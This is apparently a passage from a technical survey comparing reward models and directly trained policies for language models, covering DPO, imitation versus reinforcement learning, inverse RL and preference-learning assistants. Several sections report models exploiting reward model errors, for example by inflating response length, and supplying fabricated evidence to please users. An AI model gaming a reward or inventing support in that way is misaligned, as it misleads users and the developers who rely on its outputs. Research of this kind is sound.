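This caution makes the agent avoid everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The experiments also used linear rewards and simulated designers, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the model to several training environments, with a separate reward for each, so the designer doesn't have to find one reward that works in all of them, but a terrain that appears in none of them is still unknown to the agent.

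*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a version of this idea without a model of the designer. It generates several answers with a language model and selects the one with the highest r̂ − λα, where r̂ is the reward model's score, α is an estimate of that score's uncertainty, and λ sets how strongly uncertainty is penalised. A larger λ gives more protection against answers that the reward model overrates, but also makes the system pass over good answers that differ from those the reward model was trained on.

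## Explicit reward models and directly trained policies in language models

A language model is a policy. Its state is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics are known and fixed because adding a token always has the same effect, so swapped actions can't make a reward fail here. The prompts people write and the responses a reward has to score can still change. Language models also allow a closer comparison of rewards and policies than robots do, because developers can start both from the same network and train them on the same comparisons.

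### Two ways to train on preferences

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit an explicit reward model to their choices using the Bradley–Terry model. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that get high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference model π_ref from which it started:

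maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the expression above is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

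where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. DPO replaces r with the first term, called the implicit reward, and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely.

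For example, suppose β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the model predicts the person's choice with only 53% probability. Reaching 88% requires a difference of 2, so the odds between the two responses have to change by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. If both responses are 100 tokens long, this is only about 22% per token. DPO therefore spreads a judgement about a whole response over many small changes to individual tokens.

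### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods produce the same policy under three ideal conditions: the explicit reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the implicit one, training finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent the best policy. Both methods then fit the same model of choice to the same data, and reinforcement learning only converts the fitted reward into the policy that DPO would have found.

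Another argument is that a reward model's only information about people comes from the comparisons it was trained on, so using it to score new responses adds no human judgement.

Even so, training an explicit reward model first usually gives better results than training the policy directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested this on text summaries with the Pythia family of language models, using DPO for both methods so that only the data differed. The offline version learned directly from the human comparisons. In the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO learned from the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this lead stayed roughly constant as they reduced the number of comparisons. A round of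 online training also improved a model that DPO had already trained on those comparisons.

The experiments ruled out several simple explanations. Both versions took the same number of training steps and had the same penalty for moving away from the reference model. The advantage persisted when one model had written every response in the comparisons, so it did not depend on varied training data. In principle, a major benefit of having a reward is being able to judge cases that nobody has labelled. In another test, the reward model scored summaries for prompts that had no human comparisons, which nearly tripled the training data but barely improved the result.

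Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a system can learn the reward by seeing that routes that reach the goal without crossing walls beat all others, but to learn a policy it needs data on which way to turn in every cell. If the reward is simple, a learner needs fewer comparisons to find it, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches through all policies.

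This is Ng and Russell's argument from succinctness, except that here the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size. Swamy and colleagues therefore have to assume that large networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A larger reward model did no better.

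The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this on two tasks. For two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, online training gained about one percentage point at most. The other task was scored with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A judge has to know the reference summary to compute this score, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training gave no improvement on this task.

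### Sensitivity to individual words

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower comparison of how accurately explicit and implicit rewards rank responses that somebody else has written, leaving aside what a trained policy would write. Both kinds of reward model start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. The explicit reward is u·h, where h is the network's internal representation of the finished response and u is a list of weights. The implicit reward is β·log(π/π_ref).

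Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them need not make it do worse than an explicit one. An implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ even if the probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that writes a correct response once in a trillion attempts could learn to rank all correct responses above incorrect ones while still writing a correct one fewer than three times in a trillion.

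They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. Such a trip is easy to check but generally believed to be very hard to find. After training, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, although the language model behind the implicit reward never produced a correct cycle.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. Suppose, for example, that a model with β = 1 can answer a question with one of four words and is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". If the internal representations stay fixed, an update might double the weight of "Yes", halve that of "No", and leave the other two unchanged. The weights are then rescaled into probabilities that sum to one.

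| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.52 | +0.55 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.83 |
| Sure | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Nope | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.14 |

The model has learned that "Yes" beats "No", but it rates "Sure" and "Nope" equally, and more training of this kind won't change that. An explicit reward model instead scores the internal representation. If the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", raising the score of one raises the score of the other.

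Razin and colleagues prove the general version of this for single-token responses and fixed representations. On words that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, while the explicit reward can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised. With longer responses, the implicit reward's accuracy can fall below 50%, because making one word more likely at a given position can make its synonyms less likely there.

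They found this in an experiment with full training, where the representations could change. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses always expressed agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

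The effects were less extreme on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. Of the two training sets, UltraFeedback covers general chat and has preference labels from AI models rather than people, while RewardMATH contains solutions to maths problems. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

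| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat from the same collection | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths from the same collection | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit reward was more accurate when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit reward was 10 points ahead after training on chat, and both were close to guessing after training on maths. The common claim that explicit reward models generalise better therefore held for new wording but not for this change of subject. Razin and colleagues don't explain the reversal and leave it to later work to find out when implicit rewards consistently do better.

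### Two explanations for two different gaps

The two accounts are partly about different things. Swamy and colleagues mainly try to explain why a policy trained through a reward model writes better responses, while Razin and colleagues explain why an explicit reward model ranks given responses more accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing responses may still contribute to the quality of the trained policies.

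They do conflict on one point. Swamy and colleagues also found that explicit rewards ranked new summaries from the same collection more accurately, and they attribute this to the implicit reward being a more complicated function. An explicit reward scores the finished response once, while the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, and each term has to reflect how well the response could still turn out from that point.

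The proof about judging and writing doesn't settle this, because it shows only that an implicit reward can judge responses well without being able to write good ones. The rival hypothesis is about how many comparisons the network needs to learn to judge well, which the proof doesn't address. The experiment with Hamiltonian cycles is better evidence, since both kinds of reward learned from the same data and the implicit one did slightly better. But it is an artificial task with one right way to judge a response, and preferences about summaries are less clear-cut.

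Sensitivity to words could also explain one of the results that Swamy and colleagues cite as support for their view. ROUGE-L depends on specific words, so a reward that is sensitive to specific words is not at a disadvantage. The result for two-word summaries is harder to explain this way. Repeating the comparison of online and offline training with many paraphrases of every response in the data would be a useful test. If reliance on exact wording causes the gap, the paraphrases should shrink it, but if the cause is that judging is simpler than writing, they should make little difference.

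### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Much of the research on how language models generalise compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behaviour cloning on example responses. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts images, on two tasks and then changed a rule in each.

In the card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through streets, giving its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always includes the current rule. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of navigation steps that were correct under the changed rules.

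| Task | Before further training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Imitation made the models worse at the changed task than they were before training. In navigation, the score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, probably because the model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. The gains from reinforcement learning were mostly modest, and a model that solves 15% of the card games has not mastered the new rule. Reinforcement learning also depended on imitation, because Chu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on examples to stabilise the format of its answers.

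Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, trace part of the problem to the loss function used for imitation. The standard loss for a token in the example response is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The slope of this loss with respect to p is −1/p, so it is 50 times as steep at a probability of 1% as at 50%. Wu and colleagues show that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 for anything else, multiplied by 1/p. Training therefore puts the most weight on reproducing the wordings the model considers least likely.

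Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) fixes this with one line of code that multiplies each token's loss by p, treated as a constant. This cancels the factor and gives every token the same weight. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on 100,000 worked maths problems, its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 31.6 with DFT and to 18.0 with ordinary SFT. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, reached 32.0 on the same benchmarks. The 7B model improved from 21.3 to 37.2 with DFT and to 23.6 with SFT.

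On these benchmarks, the change closes nearly all of the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning. But the benchmarks contain new problems under familiar rules, so they don't show that DFT would cope with a rule change, such as kings counting as 13. DFT is also bad at teaching new facts, because it gives less weight to anything to which the model assigns low probability. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

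Training data also matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap for vision-language models by filtering the examples used for SFT. It also cites evidence that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs can reason better than those trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation may therefore perform poorly because of poor examples or a poor loss function, rather than because copying is inherently limited.

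None of these results shows that a reward inferred from people transfers better than a policy. In the card game, a program checks whether the equation uses every card and equals 24, so the reward is correct by construction, even when the rule changes. A program can also check the final answer in the maths experiments. The benefit comes from practising against a correct score, as it did for LLaRP in the simulated houses. But no program can check whether a person would find a response tactful or a summary useful, so a reward for these qualities has to be inferred from people and can be wrong.

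### Inferring a reward from example responses

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from the same examples that SFT trains a model to copy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents one such method, PARED. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote all the examples. They are 4,000 responses, half for adults and half for children, to prompts from a public collection about helpfulness and harmlessness.

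PARED describes each response by eight numbers. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, Gemma 3 27B, one is the length, and the other five describe the topic. A simple classifier learns from these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish the examples from the responses of the policy being trained. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is one of the examples. As the policy improves, the classifier retrains on the policy's latest responses. The robot experiments used the same adversarial method, but PARED's much smaller set of features makes its reward easy to inspect.

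The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's responses with those of the original on 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| Inferred reward | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Gemma's two ratings as the reward | 72.4 | – |
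| SFT, then Gemma's two ratings | 73.8 | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | – |
| SFT, then inferred reward | 85.8 | 65.5 |

With 4,000 examples, copying them worked better than inferring a reward from them, and doing both worked best. With only 500, inferring a reward worked better than copying, as expected from the argument from succinctness.

The comparison isn't quite fair to SFT, however, because PARED also uses ratings from a much larger model. When training started from the original model, maximising the average of those two ratings worked as well as maximising the inferred reward, so the examples added nothing measurable. They made a clear difference only when training started after SFT, where maximising the average rating lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, while maximising the inferred reward raised it.

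The choice of features mattered even more. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the list, the inferred reward reached 84.6% without any SFT, compared with 79.0% for copying. The method cannot identify the better list from the examples, so a developer has to choose a good one beforehand or try several.

Results on other models and data were mixed. For Gemma 3 4B, SFT followed by the inferred reward won 61.8% of comparisons, ahead of SFT alone at 50.1%, but SFT followed by Gemma's ratings won 75.9%. With new examples from DeepSeek-V3.2 on UltraFeedback prompts, the inferred reward won 71.7% on its own and 66.6% after SFT, while SFT alone won 56.1%. The study is good evidence that an inferred reward can improve on imitation alone, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request because the test prompts always came from the same collection as the training prompts. Its rewards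 also describe two broad audiences rather than individual users.

### Optimising against a reward model

A reward model learns from responses that an earlier model wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes what the language model writes, favouring responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the standard account of this problem, reward model over-optimisation, in a 2023 paper.

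The formula for the best policy shows how a rare error in a reward model can become common after training. Suppose a reward model correctly scores all ordinary responses 0 but wrongly scores one bad kind of response 3, and the original model produces that kind once in a thousand attempts. A test on randomly sampled responses would put the reward model's accuracy at around 99.9%. Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 0.5, the bad kind makes up 29% of the trained model's responses, and with β = 0.3 it makes up 96%. A weaker penalty (a lower β) increases the influence of the reward model's correct scores as well as its errors.

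PARED had this problem with length. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues started from the SFT model and stopped retraining the classifier, which had given length a positive weight. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged 532. By the end, a randomly chosen example scored higher than a randomly chosen policy response under the learned reward only 7.6% of the time. The policy's win rate was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% for the SFT model.

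With continued retraining, the classifier learned that length was no longer a sign that a response came from the examples. Response length settled near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%. When length was not among the features, retraining made little difference (the win rate was 84.6% with retraining and 83.7% without), presumably because no other feature was as easy to exploit.

Retraining is simple for PARED because the examples provide a fixed standard. Retraining a reward model based on human comparisons requires new comparisons, which are expensive. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to retrain without them. They first train the policy on its own responses, ranked by the current reward model. Assuming this has improved the policy, they then retrain the reward model to prefer the new policy's responses to the old policy's,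 and use it to train the policy again.

This method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that corrects for response length, from 23.1% to 54.1%. Iterative DPO without updates to the reward model reached 47.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, the first method reached 38.4% and iterative DPO without the updates reached 34.7%.

The assumption behind the retraining is risky. If the first round taught the policy to exploit an error in the reward model, the new responses are worse than the old ones, and the retrained reward model will score them even further above the old ones. Shi and colleagues filter out pairs in which the new response scores much lower than the old one, but they use the existing reward model, which would give high scores to responses that exploit its errors. They also use that model's scores to select the best version of the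 policy. The benchmark results suggest that exploited errors didn't dominate after one round of retraining, but they don't show what would happen after many.

### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

Another way to reduce these errors is to build reward models that stay accurate on a wider range of responses. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. A discriminative reward model scores each response, like the explicit reward models above. A generative one is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and writes "A" or "B" to show which is better. In a preliminary test, the discriminative model was more accurate on new comparisons from the training collection, and the generative one was more accurate on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network overfits more easily when it learns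 to output only a score.

GRAM, the paper's own model, adds a training stage that needs no preference labels, in which it learns to generate two different responses to each prompt. It then learns from labelled comparisons with label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. The paper shows that this amounts to the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a term that discourages very large differences in score. Trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRAM had an average accuracy on RewardBench 11.0 points higher than an ordinary discriminative model and 5.1 points higher than an ordinary generative one.

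Most work on reward models, including that of Razin and colleagues, measures generalisation as accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. This is convenient, but a reward that does very well on this measure can still lead to bad behaviour, as it did with the robot arm that spun in place. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. In their experiments, explicit rewards also produced larger differences between the scores of two responses, which makes reinforcement learning easier because a policy learns little from nearly equal scores.

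How well a classifier ranks a pair of texts also depends on what kind of pair it is. PARED's classifier for children, trained on responses from the model GPT-OSS-20B, scored a random example above a random response from that model 91% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues then used it to choose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses to the same prompt. The chosen response beat a randomly selected one in only 62.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They attribute this partly to the 16 responses being very similar.

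## Assistants that infer a user's preferences and apply them to new tasks

A personal assistant has to learn from one user, who may give it only a few corrections. Retraining a language model for each user is expensive, so many assistants leave the model unchanged, store text in a memory, and add passages from it to the prompt. The memory can hold past examples to imitate, such as "booked JetBlue, $300, nonstop", or preference statements that the model has inferred, such as "likes JetBlue but minds high fares". A preference statement acts as a reward function written in words, with the language model as the planner, but it rarely records how much each preference matters.

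### Preferences inferred from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest early comparison of the two designs in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Their assistant summarises documents or turns notes into emails, and the user corrects each draft before using it. They judge each draft by how many tokens the user inserts, deletes or replaces, with fewer being better.

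The CIPHER method prompts GPT-4 after each substantial user edit to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores this description with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar stored documents, has GPT-4 merge their preferences into one, and writes a draft that follows it. If the user changes almost nothing in the draft, CIPHER stores the merged preference.

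GPT-4 also played the user. It had a different hidden preference for each source of documents, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. The assistant did not know the source. The table gives the total edit cost over 200 documents, averaged over three runs. The methods that look up similar documents all use five of them and share the same numerical representation.

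| What the assistant uses | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits, as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| Similar past edits, from which it infers a preference while drafting | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| Stored preferences from similar documents (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

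Imitating past edits reduced the editing that summaries needed by a fifth but didn't help with emails. CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. The method in the fourth row also infers preferences, but it did slightly worse than imitation on summaries, so inferring a preference is not enough by itself. Explaining one edit at a time, before there is a new draft to write, probably produces a cleaner description. Using a single preference for all documents made summaries worse than no learning, because it applied the style of one source to the others.

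The set-up favoured preference statements because the hidden preferences were themselves short written descriptions and the same model wrote the edits and the explanations. People took part only in a small check, in which seven judges preferred CIPHER's summary to the imitating assistant's in 11 of 15 pairs, and three people edited drafts to fit preferences the researchers had assigned. After the first few rounds, every document came from a source the assistant had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show how CIPHER would handle a new kind of document.

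### Descriptions, choices and questions

Users could also write the preference statement themselves. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. To measure how well people describe what they want, Ellis and Huang had 267 online participants choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices themselves. Real money was at stake throughout.

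Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. When an AI system wrote the instructions, predictions were about as accurate as those from the full set of choices, so the lower accuracy came from what people wrote rather than from the use of language. Choices gave better predictions for about half of the participants, and instructions did for about a quarter. People who had to pick one of the two agents did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

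An assistant can ask users about their preferences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which GPT-4 interviews a person for up to five minutes and then predicts their judgements on new cases. The 388 human participants gave their own opinions on which online articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which email addresses a website should accept. The score is the probability that GPT-4 gives to the person's actual answer, so a prediction of 80% "yes" scores 0.8 if the person says yes and 0.2 if they say no.

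GATE used three styles of interview: invented cases to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the participant in all three domains, although the difference was not statistically reliable for the moral question. For articles, open-ended questions worked significantly better than having people label existing articles. The opposite held for the lotteries, where examples worked better than descriptions. This may be because a choice between lotteries depends mainly on the person's attitude to risk and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, but a label on one article reveals little about a person's other interests.

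Users can also describe their own preferences incorrectly. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In the email domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse when it had participants' own paragraphs than when it had no information about the participants.

Li and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. The characters behaved much as people did in the article and email tasks, but not in the moral one. Results from simulated users, including those of Gao and colleagues, therefore need to be checked with people, especially where moral values are involved.

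### A preference stated many turns earlier

An assistant may have the right preference in its prompt and still not use it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that tests for this. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Each of the 1,000 pairs of preference and question is written so that a generic answer is likely to go against the preference. The user may state the preference outright, reveal it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or mention it in passing. Language models helped to write the pairs, so the preferences are not those of real users, but the unrelated conversation between the preference and the question comes from real chats.

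After ten unrelated turns, most of the models followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time. Much of the problem was that they didn't use information they could find. On restaurant questions, adding a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 7% to 91%. After 300 turns, its accuracy was 5% even with the reminder, while OpenAI's o1-preview reached 98%.

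Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 80% of the topics to copy responses it had given when reminded. On the remaining, unseen topics, it then followed preferences without a reminder better than it had with the best earlier method, which searched the conversation for relevant messages. The fine-tuned model is a policy that maps a conversation directly to a response, with no written preference statement in between.

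Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a related test to newer ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their 100 synthetic users each have ten preferences that come up in conversation and three more that a listener could deduce from those ten. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The models still did worse when conversations were longer or preferences were less explicit, and they also struggled with the deduced preferences.

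Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can overstate how well a model infers preferences. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options contain it, so a model that has missed the preference can still pick the right one because it differs from the others. Accuracy was generally closer to chance when the model saw one option at a time and had to decide whether it was suitable.

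### Habits counted outside the language model

Some preferences never come up in conversation because they are habits. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) considers an agent that is asked "Order me a cappuccino" and has six suitable skills (external tools it can call). Nothing in the request indicates which one to use, but the user may always want the same one.

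Their agent keeps the user's history outside the language model. The language model first assigns the request to a domain, such as online shopping. A small local program then scores the skills in that domain from the user's past reactions. The simpler version uses the share of attempts with each skill that satisfied the user. The other version is a bandit algorithm, which also takes account of the wording of the request and adds a bonus for skills it has tried too rarely to judge. Finally, the language model checks whether the request names a skill:

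choice = the named skill, if there is one; otherwise the skill with the highest score

The tests used 60 skills in ten domains and 50 synthetic users, who each made 500 requests. In one condition, users had a fixed favourite in each domain. In the other, they chose at random but picked some options more often than others, so even an agent that knew these habits exactly would often be wrong. The table shows accuracy on held-out requests with Qwen3-30B-Instruct as the language model.

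| Agent | Fixed favourites | Varying choices |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without history | 23.9% | 24.3% |
| Language model with the last five successes in its prompt | 27.2% | 25.4% |
| Language model with the full record in its prompt | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Language model with the bandit's probabilities in its prompt | 34.1% | 26.4% |
| Bandit alone | 80.4% | 39.5% |
| Success rates, with override for named skills | 82.5% | 41.6% |
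| Bandit, with override for named skills | 84.3% | 46.2% |

The two bandit agents that involve the language model use the same kind of statistics. With fixed favourites, accuracy was 84.3% when the statistics determined the choice and 34.1% when the language model read them and chose. Gan and colleagues report that agents with the override also did best with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The version with five recent successes is a weak baseline because, if requests are spread evenly over ten domains, there is a 59% chance that none of the five concerns the current domain.

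The bandit outperformed simple success rates only when users' preferences varied. The paper describes the bandit with override as having the lowest regret (roughly the number of wrong choices in 500 rounds) at every level of variation, but in its own results for fixed favourites, the simpler method had a regret of 126.3, compared with the bandit's 135.7. Exploring leads to more wrong choices than it prevents when the user always wants the same thing.

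The paper proves that the statistics eventually help if they are accurate enough. The lasting error in the estimated proportions must be less than half the gap between the language model's error rate and that of an agent that chooses skills in the same proportions as the user. This guarantee applies only after enough rounds, but the rule starts relying on the statistics at the first request. The rule also sets them aside only when the user names a skill. A user who says "order me a cappuccino, I'm leaving in five minutes" may want the fastest shop, but the agent would still order from the usual one.

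This agent learns something closer to a policy than to a reward function. It keeps separate records for each user, domain and skill, so it can't use a preference for cheap coffee when choosing flights, and it has no record for a newly added coffee shop. If the usual shop doubles its prices, the agent keeps ordering there until the user complains often enough.

### Carrying a preference to a different task

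*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) repeats the comparison between stored examples and inferred statements, using preferences from real conversations. Its 66 cases come from two knowledge workers, one of whom is an author of the study. In one case, a user corrects a product analysis for focusing on market share instead of who uses the product and how. Six weeks later, the user asks about another product without mentioning the earlier correction.

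Each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen-Max and GPT-4o) answered the later request with no history, with the whole earlier conversation, or with a preference statement it had written from that conversation. Another language model rated how well each answer met the preference, from 0 to 2. Compared with no history, the average rating was 0.20 points higher with the full conversation and 0.24 points higher with the preference statement. The difference between these two gains was not statistically reliable, so the test did not reproduce CIPHER's clear advantage over stored examples. One possible reason is that each model received a single conversation already known to be relevant, whereas Gao and colleagues' imitating assistant had to work from five long documents and their corrections.

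Both kinds of memory increased the share of answers with fabricated evidence, from 5.8% without history to 10.1% with the full conversation and 10.4% with the statement. In two examples that Yang and Liu examine, the user preferred specific evidence and the model supplied specifics that its material didn't support. Such an answer looks more like what the user asked for but is less useful to them, as when a language model exploits an error in a reward model.

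Evidence from a larger number of real users is also mixed on whether to condense a user's history. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses years of Amazon reviews to test whether language models can predict a customer's later ratings and purchases. For book ratings, GPT-5 was off by 0.33 stars on average when it read the full history and by 0.42 with Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves selected memories. Claude 4 Sonnet did better with Mem0, with an average error of 0.49 stars compared with 0.67 for the full history. The benchmark also includes predictions for one type of product from reviews of other types. Zhang and colleagues consider such histories promising, although good ways of using them remain largely unexplored.

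Which preferences a model is given can matter more than how many. *PACIFIC* (2026) tested models on questions that none of the user's listed preferences answered directly. Accuracy rose from 46.25% to 82.5% when the prompt contained preferences from other domains that reflected the same personality trait. Adding unrelated preferences could distract the model. This approach works only if a person or system has first sorted the preferences by trait.

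Preferences can also transfer across domains without being written down. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a model so that a small set of its weights can be adapted to a user from a few examples. On the HiCUPID benchmark, this reduced the loss of performance in unfamiliar domains by a relative 47.9%.

### Preferences applied where they don't belong

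PrefEval only includes questions to which the preference applies, so a model that applied every preference to every question would do well on it. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, also test models on questions to which the preference does not apply. For example, if a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, an assistant that finds and applies the stored preference will recommend the wrong music.

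RPEval, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell when to ignore a preference, when to use it alongside general suggestions, and when to let it determine the answer. GPT-4.1 generated the users and requests, and people checked the test cases. When the right decision was to ignore a single preference, people did so 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the prompt told the models to judge whether the preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but these three models' scores don't support a simple trend, because the smallest model did worst.

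Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, is a pragmatic listener that takes its prior from the stored preferences and updates it on the wording of the request. Suppose that, from memory alone, the assistant gives a 70% probability that the user wants rhythmic music and 30% that they want calm music. The user then asks for "something to help me sleep", which a user who wanted rhythmic music would say 2% of the time and one who wanted calm music would say 40% of the time. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood gives 0.014 for rhythmic music and 0.12 for calm music, so the assistant should be about 90% confident that the user wants calm music. An assistant that only looks for memories resembling the request ignores how likely the user would be to choose these words under each preference.

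RP-Reasoner improved the models' decisions on the benchmark and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad responses from a large commercial assistant. Such evidence from a deployed product is rare. But because the set included only bad responses, this test doesn't measure how often the method would make a good response worse.

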